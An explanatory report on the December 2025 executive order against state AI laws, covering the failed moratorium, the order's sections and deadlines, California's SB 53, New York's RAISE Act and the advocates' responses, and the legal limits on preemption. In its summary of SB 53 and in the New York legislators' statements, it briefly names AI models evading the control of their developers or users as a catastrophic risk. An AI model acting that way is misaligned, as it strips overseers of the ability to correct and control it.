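# Safety Advocates' Response to the December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

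## The executive order, the state laws it threatened and the groups behind them

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice that year declined to block state artificial intelligence (AI) laws by statute. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a team of lawyers to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some federal grants to states whose laws his administration considers too burdensome. The laws at risk included California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which AI safety advocates had worked hard to get through the state legislatures. The groups behind these two laws replied that a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and began working to protect what they had already won.

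That reply rests on the difference between an order and a law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can expressly override state laws by statute. Lawyers call this preemption. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. He can use it to announce a policy, but he generally cannot use it to override a state statute, and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Trump did not claim to do so here. Trump could, however, direct officials to take steps that might lead to preemption later, or that would make AI laws expensive for states to keep.

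### Two failed attempts in Congress

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through an act of Congress, which would have been a surer route than an executive order. In the spring of 2025, they put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill, that year's large tax and spending package. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion program that pays states to extend high-speed internet. States would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws.

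Accounts differed on how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz was using $500 million of new funding, about 1.2% of the program, to reopen every BEAD grant already awarded. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, read the final drafts more narrowly, as putting existing grants at risk only in states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million.

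The provision's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations as far apart politically as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final voting session, as reported in Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1.

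That tally overstates the opposition to preemption itself. Cruz was among the 99 after the deal fell through, and a photograph in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) shows him standing beside Trump when he signed the order in December.

Supporters tried again in November with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump called in a social media post for a federal standard in that bill or another, FedScoop reported. The wording of the proposed rider was still unclear in early December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December the House Majority Leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the rider, though he was still looking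 for another. Negotiators released the final text on 7 December, and MeriTalk confirmed that they had left preemption out. Trump signed his order four days later.

The law firm Morrison Foerster sorted the year's proposals into two kinds. One was a flat ban on state regulation, which some lawyers think Congress has no power to impose, and the other was a condition on federal money. Trump's order adopted the funding condition without an act of Congress. Bullock considered this a serious legal difference, because an agency action that is lawful when a statute authorizes it can be illegal otherwise.

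### What officials had to do, and by when

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the signed text published in the Federal Register, has nine sections. Sections 3 to 8 assign tasks to officials.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 (30 days) |
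| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names the "onerous" ones (the Commerce list) | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying BEAD non-deployment funds to states with laws on the Commerce list | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Assess whether they can put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
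| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list appears |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
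| 8 | The president's AI adviser and his science adviser | Draft a recommendation to Congress for a preemptive federal law | None |

Nearly all of this is measured against one sentence in section 2, which makes it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" framework. The order doesn't define "onerous", so the Commerce Department has to. At a minimum, the department's list must include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The first description fits Trump's complaint about Colorado. The second could cover the laws in California and New York, which are built on disclosure.

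The BEAD notice can bar a state only if Commerce has put one of its laws on that list, and the FCC's 90 days start only when the list appears. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes the litigation as depending on the list too, with Commerce first identifying laws and the Task Force then taking them up. But section 3 lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law that is inconsistent with the policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it, on the ground that the law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Attorney General can therefore sue before Commerce publishes the list.

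Section 5(a) covers only non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left for purposes other than building networks, which Bullock estimated at $21 billion or more. Section 5(b) is broader. It covers discretionary grants across the whole government and can affect any state whose laws conflict with the order's policy, even if the state is not on the Commerce list. Agencies are to consider asking states that already have conflicting laws for a binding promise not to enforce them while the grant runs. The BEAD exclusion applies only as far as federal law allows, and section 9 requires officials to carry out the entire order consistently with applicable law.

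Officials missed most of the important deadlines. By late April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), Commerce had published neither its list nor the broadband notice, and the FTC had not issued its policy statement. Only the recommendation to Congress, which had no deadline, had appeared; the White House released the four-page document in March. The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the proposal warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. In September, Commerce's broadband agency issued rules for part of the leftover BEAD money. Guidance on other uses would have to wait for a new bidding round, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).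 The steps of that round add up to as much as nine months.

Section 8 tells the two advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These widely noticed exceptions limit only the advisers' recommendation to Congress. As Bullock observed, the Task Force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one. ABC News reported that the White House said it would leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but this is a statement of intent that the White House can revise. Bullock also doubted that a blanket policy of sparing such laws would last, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes to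 fit it.

### From the November draft to the signed text

A draft had been public for three weeks when Trump signed the order. The news outlet Transformer published it on 19 November in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Rumored Trump EO*, reproduces the wording. The draft's working title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", was blunter than the final one.

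The draft's opening section attacked AI safety legislation. It called California's new law, which could only be SB 53, "complex and burdensome", and said the law rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It blamed the California and Colorado laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve private interests, so the draft was accusing the people who had campaigned for the laws of bad faith.

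The signed order drops the draft's language about catastrophic risk and regulatory capture, and the only state law it names is Colorado's. In it, Trump complains of a patchwork of 50 regimes, of states forcing "ideological bias" into models, and of states regulating beyond their own borders. The exceptions in section 8 are also new. Morrison Foerster noted that the draft had stalled after it leaked and that many members of Congress, including some Republicans, opposed it. Trump plausibly softened the language so that he could issue the order, though nobody has documented the reasons.

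The final order also differs from the draft in less conspicuous ways. The draft directed the Task Force to challenge "State AI laws" without qualification, while the final version limits it to laws inconsistent with the order's policy. Commerce was originally told to measure state laws against the policy in section 1, the same section that attacked California, but must now use the single sentence in section 2. It may also use its evaluation to praise state laws that promote innovation.

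Bullock estimated that this change lowered the chance of the administration targeting SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable", and called it a minor win for people worried about AI safety. That seems about right. The drafters removed the insult, but Commerce still has to look for laws that compel disclosure, and the FCC still has to consider a federal disclosure standard, which Bullock took to be aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

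### The three state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to carry out the recommendations of a working group on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis available to legislators in the bill's last days, calls the approach "very light-touch".

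The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size must write and publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk is specific. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

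- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law lets a company choose its own safety thresholds and precautions, so long as it discloses them and follows them. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model. It must also notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

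Legislators weakened SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. Bullock said the law merely requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. That makes it hard to defend calling SB 53 "burdensome" on its own. The argument about a patchwork is harder to dismiss, because complying with many different state laws at once could be costly even if each law were light.

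New York's RAISE Act mirrors many of California's requirements, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had already passed the bill when Trump signed his order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it later that December, with amendments to follow.

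The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205 of 2024, required businesses that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful disadvantage based on race, sex or another protected trait. It has little to do with catastrophes or the largest models. In the order, Trump objects that a company trying to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups might have to make its model produce false results.

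Colorado's own leaders were uneasy about the act. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but later supported federal preemption of state AI laws as a way to get rid of it, Bullock reported. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed the law by July 2026, when the FTC's proposed statement put Colorado back in the news.

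### The groups

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that helps develop the bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. SB 53 had three sponsors. Encode, which the Assembly analysis lists under its older name, Encode Justice, started as a youth movement on AI policy. Secure AI Project is a nonprofit that promotes legislation against severe harms from advanced AI. Economic Security California Action came to the subject from economic policy, and its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) reflects that background. In it, the group's director, Teri Olle, gave as much space to CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the law starts the process of creating, as to the safety rules, and argued that the benefits of AI should not go only to a handful of corporations and their investors.

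A wider coalition of labour unions, civil society organisations and AI safety groups supported the bill. Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate, also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

In Washington the most visible ally was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. ARI worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill and kept a public tracker of politicians and others who opposed preemption publicly. In ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Carson credited the result to parents, faith leaders, workers and state lawmakers, more than 290 of whom had written to Congress. The governors and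 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium in June support this picture of a large movement, though ARI has an interest in presenting it that way. The movement's breadth also means that many of the people who defended state AI laws in 2025 cared mainly about children, jobs or consumer fraud and had no particular stake in frontier AI.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation where Charlie Bullock works, sponsored none of these bills but supplied legal analysis. Bullock's first commentary came out the day after the draft leaked. In it, Bullock was confident that SB 53 would survive a challenge based on interstate commerce, but wrote "I don't know for certain" about whether the administration could lawfully withhold broadband money from states with AI laws.

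## What the groups said when the order was signed

The draft had leaked three weeks earlier, so most of the groups had a response ready when Trump signed the order. They made four claims, often in a single paragraph: that the order had no legal force over state statutes, that it removed protections without replacing them, that it served large technology companies, and that it defied a vote of Congress.

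### The sponsors and authors of the safety bills

Of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action appears to have published its own statement, *Trump’s Executive Order Hands AI’s Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025). In it, Teri Olle called the order "short on substance" but thought it would still enrich technology executives at everyone else's expense. Olle mainly argued that the public should settle AI's role through its elected representatives, and that Trump was handing that choice to a few companies. Olle asked Congress to reject federal preemption of state AI laws altogether, a stronger position than some allies took.

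Adam Billen, Encode's vice president, told NPR that states would now fear a direct attack from the administration and hesitate to protect their residents, even if courts overturned everything in the order. He thought the order was meant to create this uncertainty, because companies could do as they liked while it lasted. The interview appears in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. The third sponsor, Secure AI Project, does not seem to have commented publicly.

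ARI's president, Brad Carson, was more dismissive. In the group's press release, MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, he predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" and called it a dud both politically and legally. He considered its reading of the Constitution's commerce clause flimsy and objected to the lack of any federal replacement for the state laws. A judge could accept the first objection but disregard the second, which is about policy.

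Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court". He argued that states have set safety rules for products for decades and that AI is one more product, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. Hours before the signing, Wiener also led 20 California lawmakers in sending a letter to their counterparts in Congress, which opposed preemption and offered California's help in writing federal legislation. But the decision to sue lay mainly with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was more careful. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reports that Bonta said it was too early to decide because his office sues only when there is an action it can challenge, though he had sued the Trump administration 49 times that year.

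New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature, so its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, were defending their bill as well as opposing the order. Gounardes had already argued, in response to the leaked draft, that companies found it cheaper to buy off a president and Congress than 50 state legislatures (*Trump’s Proposed Ban on State AI Safeguards*, New York State Senate, 2025). Both sponsors repeated the charge of a sell-out on 8 December, when Trump announced that an order was coming (*Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, New York State Senate, 2025). After the signing, Gounardes added that Republicans had no plan for a national AI safety standard (*Trump’s Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk*, New York State Senate, 2025).

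### The four claims

The claim about the order's legal force had the widest support. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made it on social media before the signing, and Pat Garofalo made it in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025). Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families suing chatbot companies, called the order a symbolic gesture meant to distract the public. Robert Weissman called it "mostly bluster" in Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*.

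The critics were right that an executive order cannot preempt a state statute. The text of this one does not claim to, although Trump said when he announced it that it would preempt state AI regulations, according to Public Citizen. Several critics also described the order inaccurately. Gounardes said it banned state AI regulation. *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025) quotes Issue One, a group that works on money in politics, and ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group, both calling it a "moratorium". These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the argument that a president has no power to ban state laws.

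Adam Conner wrote in the Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order does not itself nullify any law, and that its power lies in the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. A state might win only after months or years, and legislators would have to weigh that delay before they passed anything. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, pointed out in the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess* that the order's deadlines fell during the states' 2026 legislative sessions. Legislators must also pass a budget in those sessions, so even a doubtful threat to federal money could unsettle their plans. That makes the order more serious than "bluster" suggests, and it fits Billen's fear better than Carson's confidence.

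Several critics complained that Trump was removing protections without replacing them. California State Senator Tom Umberg said this about the draft order in November, in a statement quoted in The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* (2025). In *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, the Center for Humane Technology warned of a vacuum of accountability because the order contains no national framework ready to replace state law. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, pointed to state laws on chatbots and AI-generated child abuse images that it said have no federal equivalent.

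Signing the order left every state law in force, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. A regulatory gap would open only if the lawsuits succeeded or states gave in to the funding threats. The second half of the complaint was sounder, because the order sets no safety requirement of its own, though it asks for a recommendation to Congress and an FCC proceeding on disclosure. *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), by the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, found hardly any policy in the order beyond encouraging adoption and keeping burdens low.

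Public Citizen offered the most evidence of technology companies' influence. Weissman put the industry's spending on campaign contributions and lobbying at $1.1 billion or more during and since the last election cycle, and noted that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was himself a technology investor. He also said companies would prefer to fight in Washington because they are weaker in the state capitals. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) made a similar argument about donors. The spending makes industry influence likely, but it is not evidence of whether differing state laws are costly. "Big Tech" was also a loose description of the other side, since Anthropic had backed SB 53.

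When the draft leaked, Carson of ARI called it "obvious overreach" because the Senate had rejected preemption tied to broadband money by 99 to 1, according to MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025). Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said Congress had rejected preemption twice, including in the defence bill, as quoted in Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). These defeats are strong evidence that Trump lacked the votes for the versions proposed, but weaker evidence that Congress opposes preemption in principle.

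### Who stressed what

The groups most closely associated with frontier AI safety said surprisingly little about catastrophe. Olle described SB 53 as a law about transparency, whistleblowers and public computing, and cited harms such as chatbots that endanger children, software that helps landlords coordinate rents, and grocery prices set by surveillance. Carson spoke of children, workers and consumers. Encode had already listed similar concerns when it campaigned against the moratorium in mid-2025, including children's safety online, scams against the elderly and risks to patients. Only the New York legislators said much about catastrophic risk, mostly in the background notes to their press releases, which mention bioweapons, automated crime and the loss of control over AI systems.

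The choice made tactical sense, since much of the coalition that had beaten the moratorium cared mainly about other things. But it also meant that readers of these statements would learn little about why anyone wanted SB 53 or the RAISE Act in particular.

Consumer and civil rights groups focused on discrimination, fraud, pricing and the democratic process. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told Bedayn that a president who overrides state laws by order is bypassing the democratic process. Conservatives complained about being shut out. Populists in Trump's movement pitched two alternative drafts to the White House in the week of the signing, but it used neither, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had publicly said he preferred an alternative that would not bar state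 laws. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told NPR that Trump had lost a chance to lead his party through a broad consultation. Toscano objected largely to how Trump had made the decision, so a better process might have satisfied him.

The child safety exception could have split this coalition. Sacks said at the signing that the administration would protect children's safety laws, and he had earlier promised online that "4 C's" were safe: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. But the exception limits only the recommendation to Congress. Conner pointed out that the drafters could address one of the four, censorship, in the enforcement sections when they wanted to, since the Commerce list must cover laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs". Those sections don't protect child safety laws. Mock, drawing on conversations with governors'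 offices, accused Sacks of misinforming Republican governors about this.

None of the child safety groups publicly welcomed the exception. Fairplay's *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025) largely accepted it as written but predicted that it would fail in practice. Fairplay recalled an earlier proposal in Congress that was also presented as sparing child safety laws but would have preempted state limits on addictive algorithms and on the use of children's data. In Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), James Steyer called the order an "outrageous betrayal" of the states and did not mention the exception.

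Laws that deal only partly with children were a further problem. Josh Becker, a California state senator who had co-authored one such law on companion chatbots, told KQED that he didn't know whether the exception covered it. Politicians were less united in their opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, said she would work with Trump on the federal framework, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. She has long campaigned to protect children and artists online, so the promises on those subjects may have helped persuade her.

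### The case for the order

The order's supporters had a serious argument that holds even if a president cannot preempt state law. Developers sell AI models nationally as general-purpose products, so if states impose conflicting rules, a developer must track and satisfy all of them. Large companies can absorb the legal costs more easily than small ones. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws could deprive small businesses and start-ups of tools they need to compete. Congress could solve this with a single law but had not. On this view, Trump was right to use the powers he had to press for one.

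Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the case most fully. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, he said the order deliberately increased the pressure for federal action. He also thought it moderate, because it asks Commerce to assess laws on their merits instead of treating them all alike and lets states govern their own purchasing. Castro conceded that executive action alone cannot resolve the issue, and the Chamber likewise wanted Congress to make the policy permanent. Another supporter, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, called 50 sets of core technical rules "self-sabotage" but wanted states to keep their traditional role in consumer protection, fraud, privacy and criminal law, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025).

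How bad the patchwork was depends on what one counts. Sacks said at the signing that states had more than 1,000 AI bills under consideration and had already passed over 100. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by KQED, counted about 100 laws adopted by 38 states in 2025. The Transparency Coalition, cited by The Markup, counted more than 70 in 27 states. Many such laws are narrow, covering election deepfakes or a government's own use of AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals found only four states, Colorado, California, Utah and Texas, with laws that set some AI rules across the private sector, Bedayn reported. Companies can reasonably plan for the pending bills, but they don't have to comply with them unless they become law.

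### The reply

Bores responded to the patchwork argument in a radio interview, WHRO's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025). He accepted that 50 different state standards with no federal one could in theory hold back development. But he said that frontier AI had one transparency standard, California's, and one pending safety standard, New York's. If Congress feared a patchwork, he said, it should pass a national law, which he was proposing as a candidate for the House. He argued that Congress's failure to agree on a law was no reason to stop states from protecting people in the meantime.

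Bores also denied that his bill was onerous. He estimated that it would cover five to seven companies and said it largely held them to commitments they had already made voluntarily. Such narrow coverage is a good answer to the start-up argument. SB 53's heavier duties also fall only on the largest developers, so a small company using AI has little to fear from them. But the answer is weaker for laws like Colorado's, which reached ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring or lending. The version of Bores's bill that New York's legislature passed also went beyond disclosure, because it would have stopped a company from releasing a model that failed the company's own tests.

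He argued, less convincingly, that nobody could have thought the laws onerous, since neither the attorney general nor any company had sued over them. There was little to sue over, because SB 53 was not yet in force and Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act.

The advocates disagreed about what Congress should do instead. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC wanted a federal law that sets minimum protections and lets states add to them, which would not give companies the single rulebook they were asking for. Ruth Whittaker of the centre-left think tank Third Way came closer to the Chamber's position in *Statement on Trump’s Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, but wanted Congress to pass safety standards first and deal with the patchwork of state laws only afterwards. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California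 AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Whittaker and the Chamber were closer on the need for one national standard than on how much safety it should require and whether state laws should survive until it exists.

Advocates also cited public opinion. Roughly four in five Americans told Gallup in September that safety should come before speed in AI development, and a Carnegie Endowment poll of Californians found nearly the same, The Markup reported. Those results indicate support for regulation, but they do not show whether people want it from their state or from Washington. Mock cited a survey about preemption itself, in which Americans opposed it by almost three to one and Trump voters by 43% to 25%.

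### Predictions that events could test

Much of what the groups said was argument, which later events could not prove right or wrong, but they also made some predictions. The table lists the main ones, with the kind of evidence that would count against each.

| Who | Prediction | Evidence against it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson and Robert Weissman | The order will fail in court | Courts strike down state AI laws at the Task Force's request, or uphold the grant conditions | MacKenzie; Public Citizen |
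| Adam Billen | States will hold back, even if courts overturn the order | States keep passing comparable AI laws | LAist |
| Jerry McNerney, California state senator | Legislators will keep proposing narrowly tailored AI bills | A marked drop in such bills | GovTech |
| Adam Conner | Suing states or withholding money will bring immediate litigation | Affected states give way without a fight | Center for American Progress |
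| Fairplay | The child safety exception will prove unreliable | Officials consistently leave child safety laws alone | Fairplay |
| Ruth Whittaker | Legal disputes will leave companies without clear rules and slow innovation | Disputes end quickly, or companies carry on unaffected | Whittaker |
| Sacha Haworth, Tech Oversight Project | The order will put Trump at odds with most Americans and his own base | His supporters come to favour it | Route Fifty |

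Bullock's forecast was more guarded than Carson's. Bullock's commentary on the order for the Institute for Law & AI again expected the frontier safety laws to survive a commerce clause challenge, but considered it entirely possible that the Task Force would defeat some other state law. One such victory would contradict Carson's forecast without affecting SB 53.

Carson's prediction also depends on the administration bringing cases. If the Task Force seldom sues, judges will have few chances to reject its theories, and the order could still influence legislators who want to avoid a fight. Billen's prediction is harder to check, because a chilling effect consists partly of bills that nobody introduces. A count of new laws would not include those bills or show which laws legislators weakened before passing them.

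## Whether an executive order or a federal agency can override a state law

Most of the critics who denied that Trump could cancel state laws did so in a sentence or two. Written out in full, their argument has three steps:

1. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, places three kinds of federal law above state law: the Constitution itself, the statutes Congress passes under it, and treaties. Courts treat a federal regulation the same way if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.
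2. Executive Order 14365 is not a constitutional provision, a statute, a treaty or a regulation of this kind.
3. The order therefore displaces no state law. States can go on enforcing their AI laws until Congress or an authorised agency validly overrides them, or a court strikes them down.

An executive order can have the force of law if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the power to issue it. In the December 2025 order, Trump invoked only the general authority of his office and cited no statute that lets him set aside a state law.

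The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican nationals on death row. Texas refused, and the Court held that the memorandum did not override the state's rules of criminal procedure. Bush was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents have the most freedom, so Trump would have a weaker case for an order about domestic AI companies.

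The order's text fits the critics' argument. In section 1, Trump wrote that a future national framework "must forbid" conflicting state laws, and that his administration had to work with Congress to get one. Under section 3, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge that a state law is unlawful. Under section 6, the FCC has to determine whether to adopt a preemptive standard. Section 9 contains a clause, common in executive orders, saying that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer facing a penalty under SB 53 could not use the order as a defence. Only section 7 is written on the assumption that federal law sometimes preempts certain state laws, since it requires the FTC to explain when it does.

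Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, made the same argument within days of the signing. EPIC contested each later federal action, none of which was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

But a president who cannot preempt state law himself can ask an agency to try. Valid federal regulations often override state statutes, so the critics' argument does not rule this out. Whether an agency can override a state law depends on what Congress has allowed that agency to do.

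### The FCC and the limits of telecommunications law

The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, including telephone networks and broadcasting. Section 6 of the order requires it to consider a disclosure standard that could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the order names no statute that would authorise such a standard. Bullock compared this with the Commerce Department's attempt under President Biden to make frontier developers file reports. The department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Even that was controversial, and Bullock knew of no comparable statute for the FCC.

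The FCC had started looking for a legal basis before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it issued two notices about state and local obstacles to building communications networks, one for wireline and one for wireless. The wireline notice had only one sentence about AI, as the legal blog Regulatory Oversight pointed out. In it, the FCC asked whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service. In the wireless notice, the FCC asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt such laws, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). This wording suggests that the FCC had no settled theory of its own, although agencies often invite comment on their own powers.

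The wireline inquiry relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids any state or local requirement that prohibits a company from providing a telecommunications service or has that effect. The FCC can preempt such a requirement after giving notice and taking comments. States can keep competitively neutral rules that are necessary for purposes such as public safety and consumer protection. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) lists past uses of this power, including against exclusive local franchises and duplicate fees for using public rights-of-way, which affected who could run a network and at what cost.

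INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, tried to connect AI laws to section 253. It argued that network companies decide where to build based partly on expected demand, and that inconsistent state rules make it hard to tell where AI applications will be viable. These companies also use AI to detect spam, route calls and serve customers. INCOMPAS therefore asked the FCC to declare that section 253 applies when a state's AI requirements "materially inhibit" building or operating a network, and to preempt such requirements.

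The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia responded six days after the signing, in Arizona and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025). Their main argument relies on two statutory definitions. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information that the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An "information service" offers the ability to generate, store, transform or retrieve information through telecommunications. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the network delivers the words unchanged, which is telecommunications. The model then generates new text, which makes the chatbot an information service.

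The states argued that the FCC has no authority to regulate information services. They cited *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court wrote that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The precedent is awkward for the administration. During Trump's first term, the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband providers and at the same time tried to stop states from regulating them. The court largely accepted the FCC's decision to give up its authority but threw out the blanket preemption.

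The states also argued that the effect of AI laws on networks is too remote. Another federal appeals court has required proof that a state rule actually or effectively prohibits service, not just that it might. The FCC had not defined AI or identified any state law with this effect. If any use of AI brought an activity within section 253, the states added, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. The example is a little extreme, but the FCC's question was broad enough to cover it.

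INCOMPAS's argument might still work against some state laws. Section 253 could plausibly preempt a law that barred telephone companies from using AI to manage their networks. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate companies that train the most capable models, and publishing a safety framework doesn't prevent anyone from laying fibre.

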